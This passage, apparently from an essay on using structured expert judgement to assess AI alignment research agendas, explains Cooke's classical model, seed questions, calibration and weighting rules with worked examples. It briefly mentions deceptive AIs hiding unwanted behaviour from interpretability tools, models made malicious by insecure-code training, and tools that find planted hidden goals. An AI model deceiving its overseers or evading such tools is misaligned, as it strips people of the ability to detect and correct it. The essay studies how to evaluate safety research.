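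A low tractability score, though, could mean either that an area needs much more money and time or that no amount of money would help. A funder should make a bigger grant in the first case and none in the second. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their important but less tractable areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years, but answers to their two questions can't distinguish between these cases. Funders do make bigger grants, such as Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, which was 16 times the sum in the survey.

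Even with hundreds of raters, a funder couldn't tell from promise scores how likely an agenda is to work. Raters judge importance on the assumption that researchers have already solved the core problems, and they judge tractability only by whether money would bring progress. They never have to estimate the chance that researchers solve those problems. Two agendas could both score 5 for importance and 4 for tractability, giving each a promise score of 20, even if one had a 60% chance of success and the other had 2%.

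### Agreeing with a statement

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, ran two rounds of polls in 2026. They show how much the results depend on the wording and the choice of panel. In the first round, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to vote on statements including "Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining". Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a vast amount of text.

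The researcher Michael Dickens objected that he didn't expect any current approach to work, whether during pretraining or after it. Brazilek replied that people should disagree with the statement if they thought alignment needed a new paradigm or if they thought post-training was enough. Someone optimistic about today's methods would therefore have voted the same way as someone who considered them hopeless, and the result couldn't help anyone judge today's agendas.

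CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* followed in July. This time 14 researchers answered privately before the public voted, and CaML reported 1,444 public votes across 15 statements. Most of the panel focused on s-risks (risks of extreme suffering on a vast scale). One reader counted about five who mainly studied animal welfare or digital sentience, and doubted that anyone would consider the panel typical of alignment researchers. CaML accepted the criticism. The choice of panel clearly mattered for the statement that, on the margin, AI work on s-risks is more important than work on existential risks. The panel averaged +1.2 and the public −1.2 on a scale from −5 to +5.

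The statement most relevant to a technical agenda was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. Most public voters (84%) agreed, but the panel was almost evenly split, with an average of +0.4 and a standard deviation of 2.6.

CaML asked people to treat their percentage agreement as their credence in the statement, and to think about roughly the next two years unless the statement specified otherwise. If −5 stands for 0% and +5 for 100%, the panel's average is a 54% chance that the tools can be fooled. This is closer to elicitation than anything in the AE Studio or IAPS surveys. But CaML couldn't tell whether a vote in the middle meant "50%" or "I don't know", and the statement doesn't specify which tools an AI must fool, or how often.

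The panel's comments are more useful than its average. One member thought AIs would evade the tools only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave an AI a lot of influence over training, such as that of its own successor. With reasonable precautions, this person didn't expect the problem to be especially hard. This may be a crux, and organisers could test it by asking for two probabilities, one with those precautions and one without.

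### Tests and probabilities

None of these organisers appears to have scored respondents on questions with known answers. The nearest thing to such a seed question in alignment comes from the researcher Owain Evans, whose team found that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in many unrelated ways. Before sharing the result, the team ran what Evans described to 80,000 Hours as "a little survey" asking people whether they could predict it, and the respondents did not expect it.

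This is a real test of judgement about alignment research, but it is a single question whose answer had already surprised the people asking it. A question that nearly everyone gets wrong also can't show who has better judgement. Outside alignment, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a more systematic test, which is to predict from summaries of two research ideas which one works better in experiments. It warns that people may prefer a "fancy" idea, such as a mathematically complex one, that turns out to be ineffective. A survey of how promising ideas look would record that preference as expert opinion.

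The probabilities researchers have given are mostly for disasters. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports answers from 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Its two questions asked for the existential risk from humanity doing too little technical safety research, and from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The first question concerns the whole field's effort, so an answer of 30% doesn't show where more effort should go. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories. Forecasts for automated alignment research could show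 the same divide, because they also depend on how much research AI can take over.

In the prediction market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders bet on what the reason will be. They gave about 1% to the option that early AGIs realise they couldn't align their own successors and work honestly with humans on the problem. These odds are conditional on an okay outcome, so a funder might mistake an agenda's high price for a high chance of success. An agenda with a 2% chance of success could be the favourite in such a market if every alternative had a smaller chance.

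The eight superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study of conditional forecasts estimated the chance that a named agenda, Superalignment, would succeed. They had proven forecasting records, which no survey of alignment researchers has required of its respondents, but they had earned those records on other subjects. Nobody had tested whether they could predict the results of alignment research.

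## How do answers to seed questions become weights?

In Cooke's classical model, an expert gets a high weight if her ranges contain the true answers about as often as she implied and are narrow enough to be useful. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives the formulas.

Three alignment researchers, Ada, Ben and Cara, answer ten seed questions. The answer to each question is a percentage, such as how often a tool found the planted misbehaviour in a set of test models. For each question, the researchers give the usual 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates.

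### Sorting the true answers into bins

The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins: below the 5th, from the 5th to the 50th, from the 50th to the 95th, and above the 95th. An expert who gives these values claims that the true value will fall in the four bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The claim is the same for every question, so the organisers can add up results from questions about percentages, dollars and days.

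Over ten seed questions, a calibrated expert should expect 4.5 true answers in each middle bin and 0.5 in each outer one. Ada's counts are (0, 5, 4, 1), Ben's are (2, 3, 3, 2) and Cara's are (4, 1, 1, 4). Ada's 90% ranges contained the true answer nine times out of ten, Ben's six times and Cara's twice.

### Statistical accuracy

The next step is to measure how far these results are from p. Write s for the share of true answers in each bin, which for Ada is (0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and N for the number of seeds. The distance is

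I = Σ s ln(s/p),

summed over the four bins, with an empty bin adding nothing. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, the measure behind the value of information. It is zero if s equals p exactly. For Ada it is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.075.

Even if an expert is perfectly calibrated, her shares will usually differ from p by chance, just as ten tosses of a fair coin often give six heads. If she is calibrated and the seeds are independent, 2NI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the four shares add up to one and any three determine the fourth. Her statistical accuracy is the probability that a variable with that distribution is at least as large as her 2NI.

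Ada's 2NI is 20 × 0.075, or about 1.5, which gives an accuracy of 0.68. A calibrated expert would do at least this badly 68% of the time, so her results give no reason to doubt her calibration. Ben's 2NI is 6.2, and his accuracy is 0.10. Cara's 2NI is 27.3, and her accuracy is 0.000005, which means a calibrated expert would do at least this badly about once in 190,000 tests.

An accuracy of 0.68 describes how well the data fit the hypothesis that Ada is calibrated, not the probability that she is. Ranges that are too wide also lower the score, though it takes many seeds to detect them. An expert whose ranges contain the truth for all 10 seeds scores 0.55, but one whose ranges contain it for all 50 scores about 0.015, because a calibrated expert's ranges would miss about five of the 50.

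### The information score

To calculate the information score, the organisers first set the limits of the flat background distribution. For a percentage, it runs from 0 to 100. For other quantities, they usually take the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, then extend it by 10% at each end. If r is the share of the background that each bin covers, the score for one question is

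Σ p ln(p/r).

An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 has bins covering 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the background, and scores 0.55. One who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The score also depends on how the probability is spread within the 90% range. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the example of an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75. Her range is three times as wide as the second expert's, but she also scores 1.15, because she put 45% of her probability between 15 and 17.

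The expert's overall score is the average across questions. Suppose Ada scores 0.8, Ben 1.5 and Cara 2.0. If all their ranges were centred on 50, those scores would correspond to 90% ranges about 30, 13 and 8 percentage points wide.

### Multiplying the two scores

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

| | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
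| Ada | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.546 | 78% |
| Ben | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.152 | 22% |
| Cara | 0.000005 | 2.0 | 0.00001 | 0.0015% |

Cara has the highest information score but almost no influence. She can raise that score by narrowing her ranges, because it doesn't depend on the true answers. But halving the width of an already narrow range adds only about 0.6. To match Ada's product, Cara would need an information score of about 105,000, so she would have to halve all her ranges some 170,000 times, even if this did no further damage to her accuracy.

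*Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) reports the same imbalance in real panels. In a typical panel of five experts and 20 seeds, calibration scores vary by four orders of magnitude, while information scores seldom vary by more than a factor of three. Information therefore matters mostly for choosing between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

### The cut-off

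The full rule also gives no weight to an expert whose accuracy is below a cut-off, α. Cooke includes the cut-off to make the weights strictly proper in the long run, meaning that an expert maximises her expected weight only by stating her true beliefs.

Paying experts in proportion to the probability they gave to the actual outcome, for example, would fail this test. An expert who believed an event was 70% likely would expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%, so she would gain by exaggerating.

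The requirement that the weights be proper doesn't fix the value of α, so the organisers use the seed questions to choose it. They start with all the experts and drop the least accurate one at a time until only the most accurate is left. At each stage they combine the remaining experts' answers to the seed questions and score the combination as if it were another expert. They keep the group whose combination has the highest product of accuracy and information.

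Ada scores 0.55 on her own. Suppose the combination of Ada and Ben puts the true answers in the bins (1, 4, 4, 1), for an accuracy of 0.83, and has an information score of 0.7. The product of these two scores is 0.58, which is higher than Ada's 0.55, so Ben stays. Cara's weight is so small that it hardly matters whether she stays.

The cut-off often removes most of a panel. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed in 2008, one expert received all the weight. A funder who had paid for a panel of a dozen alignment researchers might find it hard to accept relying on just one, especially if that researcher worked on the agenda under review.

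Experts with no weight can still affect the result, because their answers help set the background range. In the study of ice sheets and sea-level rise, only two experts had any weight in the best combination. When Hanea and Nane removed an expert with no weight from the panel, the accuracy of the combination fell from 0.7 to 0.3.

Cooke used real data to search directly for the weights that give the best combined score, and found that they generally didn't reflect how well individual experts had done. Experts could also try to manipulate this method, and would find it hard to see why a colleague with a worse record counted for more.

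One variant lets an expert's weight change from question to question by using her information score on each question instead of her average. An interpretability researcher who gives a wide range on a question about debate therefore gets less weight on that question. This would suit a panel drawn from several agendas, if the experts know the limits of their knowledge. Across 74 studies, Hanea and Nane found that these weights gave a better combined score than fixed ones 41% of the time.

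### Mixing the distributions

The organisers now apply the weights to the target questions. They turn each expert's three percentiles into a full distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each bin, then take the weighted average of the distributions. This is called linear pooling, and it is one of several rules for combining probabilities. If Ada thinks there is a 10% chance that a quantity exceeds some value and Ben thinks there is a 40% chance, the combined probability is 0.78 × 10% + 0.22 × 40%, or about 17%.

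TU Delft's *Expert selection*, from an online course on the method, gives an example with three experts and five seed questions. Expert A's ranges were narrow and missed the true answer every time, so her weight was about 0.00007. On one question, where the true answer was 24, Expert A's 90% range was 2 to 7, Expert B's was 20 to 34 and Expert C's was 20 to 28. With equal weights, the experts' combined distribution had a median of 21.8 and a 90% range of 2.6 to 32.4, while performance weights gave a median of 24.5 and a range of 20.0 to 33.1.

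Averaging the percentiles instead would be quicker, but it would give a range from 14 to 23, which no expert had proposed and which excludes the true answer.

An expert's weight depends on who else is on the panel. In the same example, Expert B had 43% of the weight and Expert C 57%. Removing Expert A, whose own weight was negligible, changed the split to 30% and 70%. Her extreme answers had widened the background ranges, which made B and C look more alike in how informative they were.

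### How much can ten seeds tell?

Ada's weight of 78% is imprecise because a single seed question can change it substantially. If one of the two true answers that fell below Ben's ranges had landed in the bin just above, his counts would have been (1, 4, 3, 2). His accuracy would then have been 0.31 instead of 0.10, which would have raised his weight from 22% to 46% and lowered Ada's to 54%.

With ten seeds the score is also crude. A bin can't hold half a true answer, so the best possible result is (1, 4, 4, 1), which scores 0.83. A perfect score of 1 takes at least 20 seeds. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same answers except for four medians. One scored 0.83 and the other 0.39, but Hanea and Nane consider both well calibrated. In their view, any accuracy above some threshold, often 0.05, is good, and nobody should read much into differences above it. The weights do depend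 on those differences, however. Ada counts for more than Ben, although he is better informed, because her accuracy is nearly seven times his.

They also found that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with so few seeds. For a panel this small, we can calculate exactly how often a calibrated expert would do at least as badly as Ada or Ben. The exact figures are 93% for Ada and 6% for Ben, compared with the approximate 68% and 10%. Using them would change Ada's weight to 89% and Ben's to 11%.

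Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 if there are up to 35 target questions and the experts can spare a day. The seeds should also be as independent as possible, because ten questions about the same model may provide only two or three separate tests.

Organisers can check how fragile a result is by removing seeds one at a time and recalculating. Cooke and Goossens did this for a study of Dutch property investment with 16 seeds about office rents, in which one portfolio manager had received all the weight. Removing any one of eight of these seeds changed the combined forecast about as much as the experts differed among themselves. With that seed gone, the second-best expert fell behind the third, which changed the groups of experts that the cut-off procedure could select. The effect isn't always so large. In Cooke and Goossens' general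 experience, losing a seed can double or halve an expert's measured accuracy while moving the final distribution only a little. An exercise on alignment should still publish this check, because a funder ought to know if the verdict on an agenda depends on one seed.

### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

Many of the questions a funder cares about don't ask for a quantity. An agenda either reaches its goal by a certain date or it doesn't, so an expert can only give a single probability. The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score,

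(q − x)²,

where q is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. One who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

The Brier score is proper. If Ada believes that an event is 70% likely, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

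Skill is difficult to measure from yes-or-no answers because it takes many of them. A forecaster who picks the more likely outcome, gives it 70%, and is right 70% of the time is calibrated and knows something, so over many questions she will beat a rival who always says 50%. But over ten questions, she has a 35% chance of getting six or fewer right, which isn't enough to beat him. Over 100 questions, her chance of failing to beat him falls to about 2%.

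Experts have to answer the same questions for their average Brier scores to be comparable, because someone who forecasts mostly near-certainties will have an excellent score without showing much judgement. *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) also points out that the average Brier score has no known reference distribution like the chi-square. The organisers therefore can't readily say how often a calibrated expert would do as badly by chance.

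Cooke's model has a version for yes-or-no questions that is meant to solve this. Experts sort events into probability bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and the organisers compare the share of events that happened in each bin with the bin's midpoint. But each bin needs its own sample, and an expert's ten forecasts might be spread over six bins, whereas every range question tests the same four probabilities.

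One rule of thumb is that a bin should hold enough questions for an expert to expect at least four events that happen and four that don't. The 0–10% bin would need 80 questions, and all ten bins together would need 288, even if the forecasts fell into them in exactly the right numbers. Hanea and Nane studied forecasts from a four-year geopolitical tournament, and no participant in their data had answered more than 96 questions.

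They proposed a score that might work with fewer questions. It compares the number of events that happened with the number the expert's probabilities implied. Its obvious weakness is that errors can cancel out. An expert who gave 95% to ten events that never happened and 5% to ten that did would have predicted ten events in total, and would look perfectly calibrated. On the tournament data, the new score sometimes differed from a version of Cooke's by more than 0.7 for the same forecaster, even with more than 20 questions.

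There are few real applications to learn from. *Expert opinion in project management* (1992) may be the closest to judging research agendas. It reports early results from using calibration scores to help manage projects at Delft Hydraulics, a Dutch engineering institute. In their 1999 guide, Cooke and Goossens mention a study of Dutch project managers in which younger managers gave better probabilities than older ones. But the younger managers also had more projects in the Netherlands, which were easier to predict than projects abroad. Alignment researchers' scores could differ for the same reason if some forecast routine engineering and others forecast theory.

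### Bringing the target closer to the seeds

An exercise on alignment agendas therefore has to choose between seeds that ask for ranges and seeds that ask for probabilities. With ranges, 10 or 20 questions can be enough to distinguish good experts from bad, but the target question, "Will this agenda succeed?", asks for a probability. Seeds that ask for probabilities would match the target, but the exercise would need hundreds of them.

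The organisers can't test experts on ranges and then apply the resulting weights to their probabilities. In their 2021 account of the classical model, Hanea and Nane argue that seed and target questions should have exactly the same format, and that nobody should mix ranges and probabilities in one exercise. They see no reason to assume that skill at one type of judgement carries over to another. They cite a couple of studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the relationship between two quantities.

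A better solution is to change the target from a yes-or-no question to a quantity. The first "golden rule" in Cooke and Goossens' guide is to ask about quantities that someone could observe, at least in principle, and five of the guidelines compared in *Review of SEE guidelines* also recommend this. An agenda's technical goal often contains such a quantity. The funder in the earlier example wanted a tool that would find the hidden goal in at least 95% of test models by the end of 2028. The organisers can ask in what percentage of test models the tool will find the hidden goal by that date, instead of asking whether it will reach 95%.

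Suppose Ada answers 60, 85 and 97. She puts 45% of her probability between 85 and 97, and a sixth of that interval lies above 95, which contributes 7.5%. Adding the 5% above her top value gives a 12.5% chance that the tool succeeds. Ben's answers of 80, 93 and 99 imply 35%, and Cara's answers of 96, 98 and 99 imply about 95%. With the weights from the seed questions, the panel's probability of success is 17%. With equal weights it would be 48%, mostly because of Cara, whose ranges had missed the truth eight times out of ten.

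The experts have not had to state a probability of success, and the seed questions have tested the same skill that the target question requires. The funder can also change the threshold, for example to 90% detection, and calculate a new probability from the same answers.

This works less well at the extremes. Three percentiles don't show how an expert would distribute the last 5% of her probability, so if the threshold lies beyond her top value, the probability of success depends mainly on the assumption that she would spread that 5% evenly. Asking for more percentiles, such as the 1st and 99th, would help, but experts would have to answer far more seed questions to show that they can judge such rare outcomes.

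Questions whose answers are small whole numbers also cause problems. In Hanea and Nane's example, an expert expects one of ten coral reefs to become diseased. The only lower value she can give is zero, which implies a 5% chance that fewer than zero reefs will be diseased. A question about how many of five AI companies will adopt a tool would have the same flaw. So would the original adoption criterion, which required every developer to use the tool, because a smooth distribution assigns zero probability to exactly 100%. Organisers would have to lower the threshold or leave adoption as a yes-or-no question.

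Funders with many grants can also ask about the whole portfolio. "What percentage of the 60 projects in the Alignment Project's first round will meet their own stated goals by the end of 2028?" has a measurable answer, and experts can give a range for it. The answer would help the British government decide whether to run another round, but it wouldn't show which projects to renew.

Some targets can't be observed. Cooke and Goossens discuss a model of how a radioactive plume spreads, in which the width of the plume at distance d is a × d^b. Nobody can measure a or b directly, and experts don't think in terms of them. The guide recommends asking experts about measurable quantities that analysts can use to work out the ones they need. Plume widths at several distances would work here, because the formula relates them to a and b.

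Alignment researchers have no such formula. An expert can give a range for the percentage of planted goals a tool will find in 2028, but no accepted formula turns that percentage into the chance that the tool will work on a model that outperforms human experts. The organisers could ask for that chance directly, as a probability conditional on the measured result. They should then report it separately, because the seed questions tested how well the experts give ranges, which can't justify weighting their answers to this question.

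## Does weighting experts beat counting them equally?

Performance weighting put the invented panel's probability of success at 17%, while equal weighting put it at 48%. A funder might refuse the grant on the first figure and approve it on the second, so it matters which rule has the better record. Performance weighting has usually scored higher in tests on real panels, mainly because it gives narrower ranges. But this result is an average over many panels. On a single small panel, the weights can depend heavily on which seed questions the organisers chose.

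### The record of 49 panels

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) provides the main evidence. It collects 49 studies on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Only 133 of the 516 experts gave ranges that passed a simple calibration test at the 5% level. Most panels had one or two experts who passed.

The easiest way to compare the two rules is to score both combinations on the seed questions. This favours performance weighting, because the same questions set the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weighting scored better on this comparison in 32 of 33 studies. A fairer test needs questions that were not used to set the weights, ideally the target questions, but organisers rarely learn the answers to those. Researchers therefore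 use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest.

Cooke and colleagues used 80% of the seeds to set the weights and the rest to test them. In a study with ten seeds, that left two for the test, and they averaged the results over all 45 possible pairs. Performance weighting had a higher combined score (accuracy times information) than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two rules were equally good, a result at least this lopsided in favor of performance weighting would occur about once in five million attempts. Its score was 1.63 times as high on average (geometric mean).

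Performance weighting did better because its ranges were narrower. Its average statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting. The published version of the study, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), describes this as a modest penalty, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5 in the long run.

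The difference looks larger when expressed as a rate of misses. We can calculate from the scoring formula that, with two or three test questions at a time, 90% ranges that contain the truth 90% of the time would score about 0.55 on average. Equal weighting nearly achieved this. We would expect an average of roughly 0.43 from 90% ranges that contain the truth only 75% of the time, if the misses fall evenly above and below.

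Whether narrower ranges are worth this loss depends on the decision. A funder choosing between two similar grants may learn nothing from ranges so wide that they overlap almost completely. A government worried about a small chance that a safety method fails badly should prefer the wider ranges, because ranges that are too narrow understate that chance.

Performance weighting also helped most when the panel included an accurate expert. When the best expert's accuracy was above 0.5, the weighted combination scored 2.1 times as high as the equal one, but only 1.2 times as high when it was below. In a study of treatment for obstetric fistula, all eight experts scored poorly. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) set the weights for that panel using just one or two seed questions at a time, and those weights beat equal weights in only 21 of 55 trials.

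For single best guesses, how organisers combine the answers matters more than how they weight the experts. Many average the experts' medians. The figures in the 2020 paper imply that pooling the experts' distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result reduces the typical error by about 32%, compared with about 39% when the weights are based on performance. In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their medians averaged 533, while both pooled distributions had medians close to the true answer of 200. The gain from performance weights may be smaller than it looks, because Cooke and colleagues seem to have measured it on the same questions they used to set the weights.

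### Are some experts better, or just luckier?

Performance weighting makes sense only if the experts with the best scores would also do well on other questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by scrambling each panel 1,000 times. Each time, they randomly dealt out the real answers to each seed question among a set of made-up experts, so each made-up expert had a mixture of different people's answers. If differences in score were only luck, the real panels should have looked much like the scrambled ones.

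Shuffling answers between experts can lower their average accuracy score. For example, Ada's ranges contained the truth in nine of ten answers and Cara's in two, and their scores average 0.34. If we shuffle their answers to create two made-up experts, each one's ranges will typically contain the truth five or six times. Both then score badly, and the average falls to about 0.06.

In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of its scrambled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could account for the differences in about one panel in five. They also found that scrambling reproduced the very low scores less readily than the very high ones. The evidence that some experts are consistently bad is therefore stronger than the evidence that some are consistently excellent.

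Equal weighting can be as good as performance weighting even when experts differ in skill, because ten questions may be too few to show who is better. Cooke and his co-authors argue that real differences rule this out, but in Cooke's 2013 simulations, an expert like Ben, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, had a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated colleague on ten seed questions. Weights based on such a short test will sometimes favour the wrong person, and the harm may outweigh the benefit of favouring the right one at other times. Economists similarly explain that a simple average of forecasts so often beats a more sophisticated combination because errors in estimating the weights cancel out the gain.

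### Clemen's test

The decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to ask how well Cooke's weights perform on questions that weren't used to set them. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008), he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good, it would win at least that many about 21% of the time. Clemen compared equal weighting to an index fund because stock-market experts never seem able to beat one.

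Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's results and confirmed them, but thought his method was biased. Removing a question gives more weight to the experts who answered it badly, and the new weights are then used to predict the answer to that same question.

His 2013 paper gives an example with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails they have equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is left out, the first expert's weight rises to 80% and the combined forecast rises to 68% heads, even though the missing toss was a tail. The reverse happens when a head is left out, so the weighted forecast is worse than a 50% forecast on every toss.

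The example is right, but it assumes a perfectly even set of tosses, which is the worst case for Clemen's method. Across all the sequences a fair coin could produce, a missing toss is no harder to predict than a new one. Clemen's results may still be biased, because statistical accuracy depends on all the missing questions together. If so, the bias probably also affects tests that hold out only two or three seeds, and the result of 42 out of 49 would understate the case for weighting.

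Other researchers have split the seeds differently. The table includes a study by Eggstaff and colleagues that Cooke describes in his 2013 paper.

| Comparison | Seeds held out for the test | Performance weighting won |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | One at a time | 9 of 14 panels |
| Cooke, 2008 | Half | 20 of 26 tests on 13 panels |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible number | 45 of 62 panels |
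| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | 20% | 26 of 33 panels |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2019 | 20% | 42 of 49 panels |

Many of the panels appear in more than one row, and Cooke is an author of three of the comparisons, so these five results aren't independent. The least favourable result came from outside his group. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, applied Clemen's technique to 40 panels. Colson and Cooke say that Lin and Cheng found no significant difference between the rules, but that some of their scores differed greatly from those in the original studies and that they didn't report checking their code against the standard software.

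No split is ideal when there are only ten seed questions. In 2013 Cooke recommended holding out at least eight, because with fewer it is hard to tell good ranges from bad. But that leaves two to set the weights, which may then be very different from the weights the organisers would actually use. Colson and Cooke later chose to hold out 20% for this reason, and accepted a weaker test.

### Bolger and Rowe's challenge

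In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (Bolger and Rowe, 2015), the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that unequal weights were unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is so hard to construct a reliable and valid measure of expertise. A reliable measure would give an expert a similar score on a different set of questions, and a valid one would reflect the knowledge that the target question requires. An interpretability researcher might understand models better than anyone else on a panel and still get almost no weight, because she usually gives ranges that are too narrow.

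Cooke (2015), in a reply also called *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, objected that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. They replied in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), stating in the subtitle that only experimental evidence will settle whether unequal weights are useful.

The later test with scrambled panels is good evidence that the scores are fairly reliable, at least for questions asked in the same session. Neither that test nor cross-validation shows that the scores are valid for the target questions, because both use only seed questions. To show that, researchers would have to wait for the answers to target questions and compare the two weighting rules on those.

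### Forecasting groups and coral reefs

Researchers at the University of Melbourne have tried Cooke's weights with groups that discuss their answers. In their procedure, called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each person answers alone, sees and discusses the others' answers, and answers again in private. The organisers then combine the second answers.

Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, used it in the four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament mentioned earlier. From the second year's results onwards, they put the best performers into a group of their own without telling them. Each year this group forecast better than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the one year with enough data, applying Cooke's weights within the group improved its forecasts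 slightly more. That improvement wasn't significant either, and it was measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

Discussion seemed to help. Most participants had better average scores on their second answers, and those who posted more comments and sources tended to be more accurate. But Hanea and colleagues had no control group that answered twice without discussion. A second look at the questions might have improved the scores by itself, and people who post more may already be better forecasters.

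Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, divided 58 people into eight groups and asked them 13 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef. The median group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights. Cooke's full method, which includes a cut-off that drops the least accurate experts, raised it to 0.50 with fixed weights and 0.60 with weights that varied by question. Median accuracy was the same in all three cases, so all of the improvement came from narrower ranges. Without the cut-off, fixed weights gave ranges that were hardly more informative than those from equal weights, so most of the benefit of fixed weights came from excluding people.

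In some groups, though, the best estimates from the full method were further from the truth than the median individual's. Hemming and colleagues warn that weights are not guaranteed to improve estimates, and their own test was lenient because it used the same 13 questions throughout. They still see a benefit in asking seed questions, because the answers give organisers evidence that the final combination is good, even if it weights experts equally.

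### Seven experts who could each have had all the weight

A 2018 panel on ice sheets and sea-level rise shows how unstable weights can be. It had 20 experts and 16 seeds, more of both than most panels. For the cross-validation, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight in at least one run. Seven of those eight had a weight of 0 in some runs and 1 in others, so any of the seven could have determined the panel's answer alone, depending on which three seeds the organisers left out.

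Cooke and his co-authors accept that their results validate performance weighting as a method, not any particular set of weights. A client who commissions many panels can expect it to give better combined scores on the whole, but someone relying on a single panel can't be confident that its weights favour the right people.

A larger panel may help. In *Cooke's Classical Model*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, de Nooy (2025) removed experts and seed questions one at a time from 49 studies. With 21 or more experts, removing one barely changed the accuracy of the performance-weighted combinations, partly because each person is a smaller share of a larger panel and removing someone with no weight usually makes little difference. More seed questions clearly steadied the weights that vary by question, from about 17 seed questions upwards, but de Nooy found no clear trend for fixed weights.

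### What a small alignment panel can learn from its seeds

Alignment organisers would probably have a dozen experts and 10 to 20 seed questions, which is enough to identify someone like Cara but not to rank the others. In Cooke's 2013 simulations, a 5% cut-off on ten seeds caught an expert as overconfident as Ben only 54% of the time. Cooke's rule of thumb is that telling such an expert from a good one takes about 20 seeds. Even 50 are too few to separate a calibrated expert from one whose 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time.

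It would therefore make sense to use the seed questions mainly to exclude experts who clearly fail them, and to count the rest equally. For the invented panel, dropping Cara and averaging Ada and Ben gives a 24% chance of success, without relying on the fragile preference for Ada over Ben. This is only a proposal, though the success of the Melbourne team's group of past top performers gives it some support.

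The organisers should also publish the answer under each weighting rule. The usual check leaves out one seed question at a time, and they should extend it by leaving out several at once. With 15 seed questions, there are 455 ways to leave out three, which a computer can check quickly. If the probability of success stays between 15% and 25%, the funder needn't worry much about the weights. If it ranges from 5% to 60%, the seed questions aren't enough to determine which experts to believe, and the funder would learn more from the experts' separate answers.

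Some targets, such as a tool's detection rate at the end of 2028, will eventually have known answers. If the organisers record both rules' forecasts now, they can compare them with the results then. This would be the kind of evidence Bolger and Rowe wanted, although it would take many such targets to show which rule is better.

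## What seed questions could test judgement about alignment research?

Alignment has no ready supply of seed questions, so organisers would have to write most of their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting as a whole.

### What a seed needs

The experts must not know the answer to a seed question. According to TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Questions of interest and calibration questions*, the answer should ideally come out soon after the interviews. If the result doesn't exist yet when the experts are interviewed, nobody can leak it to them.

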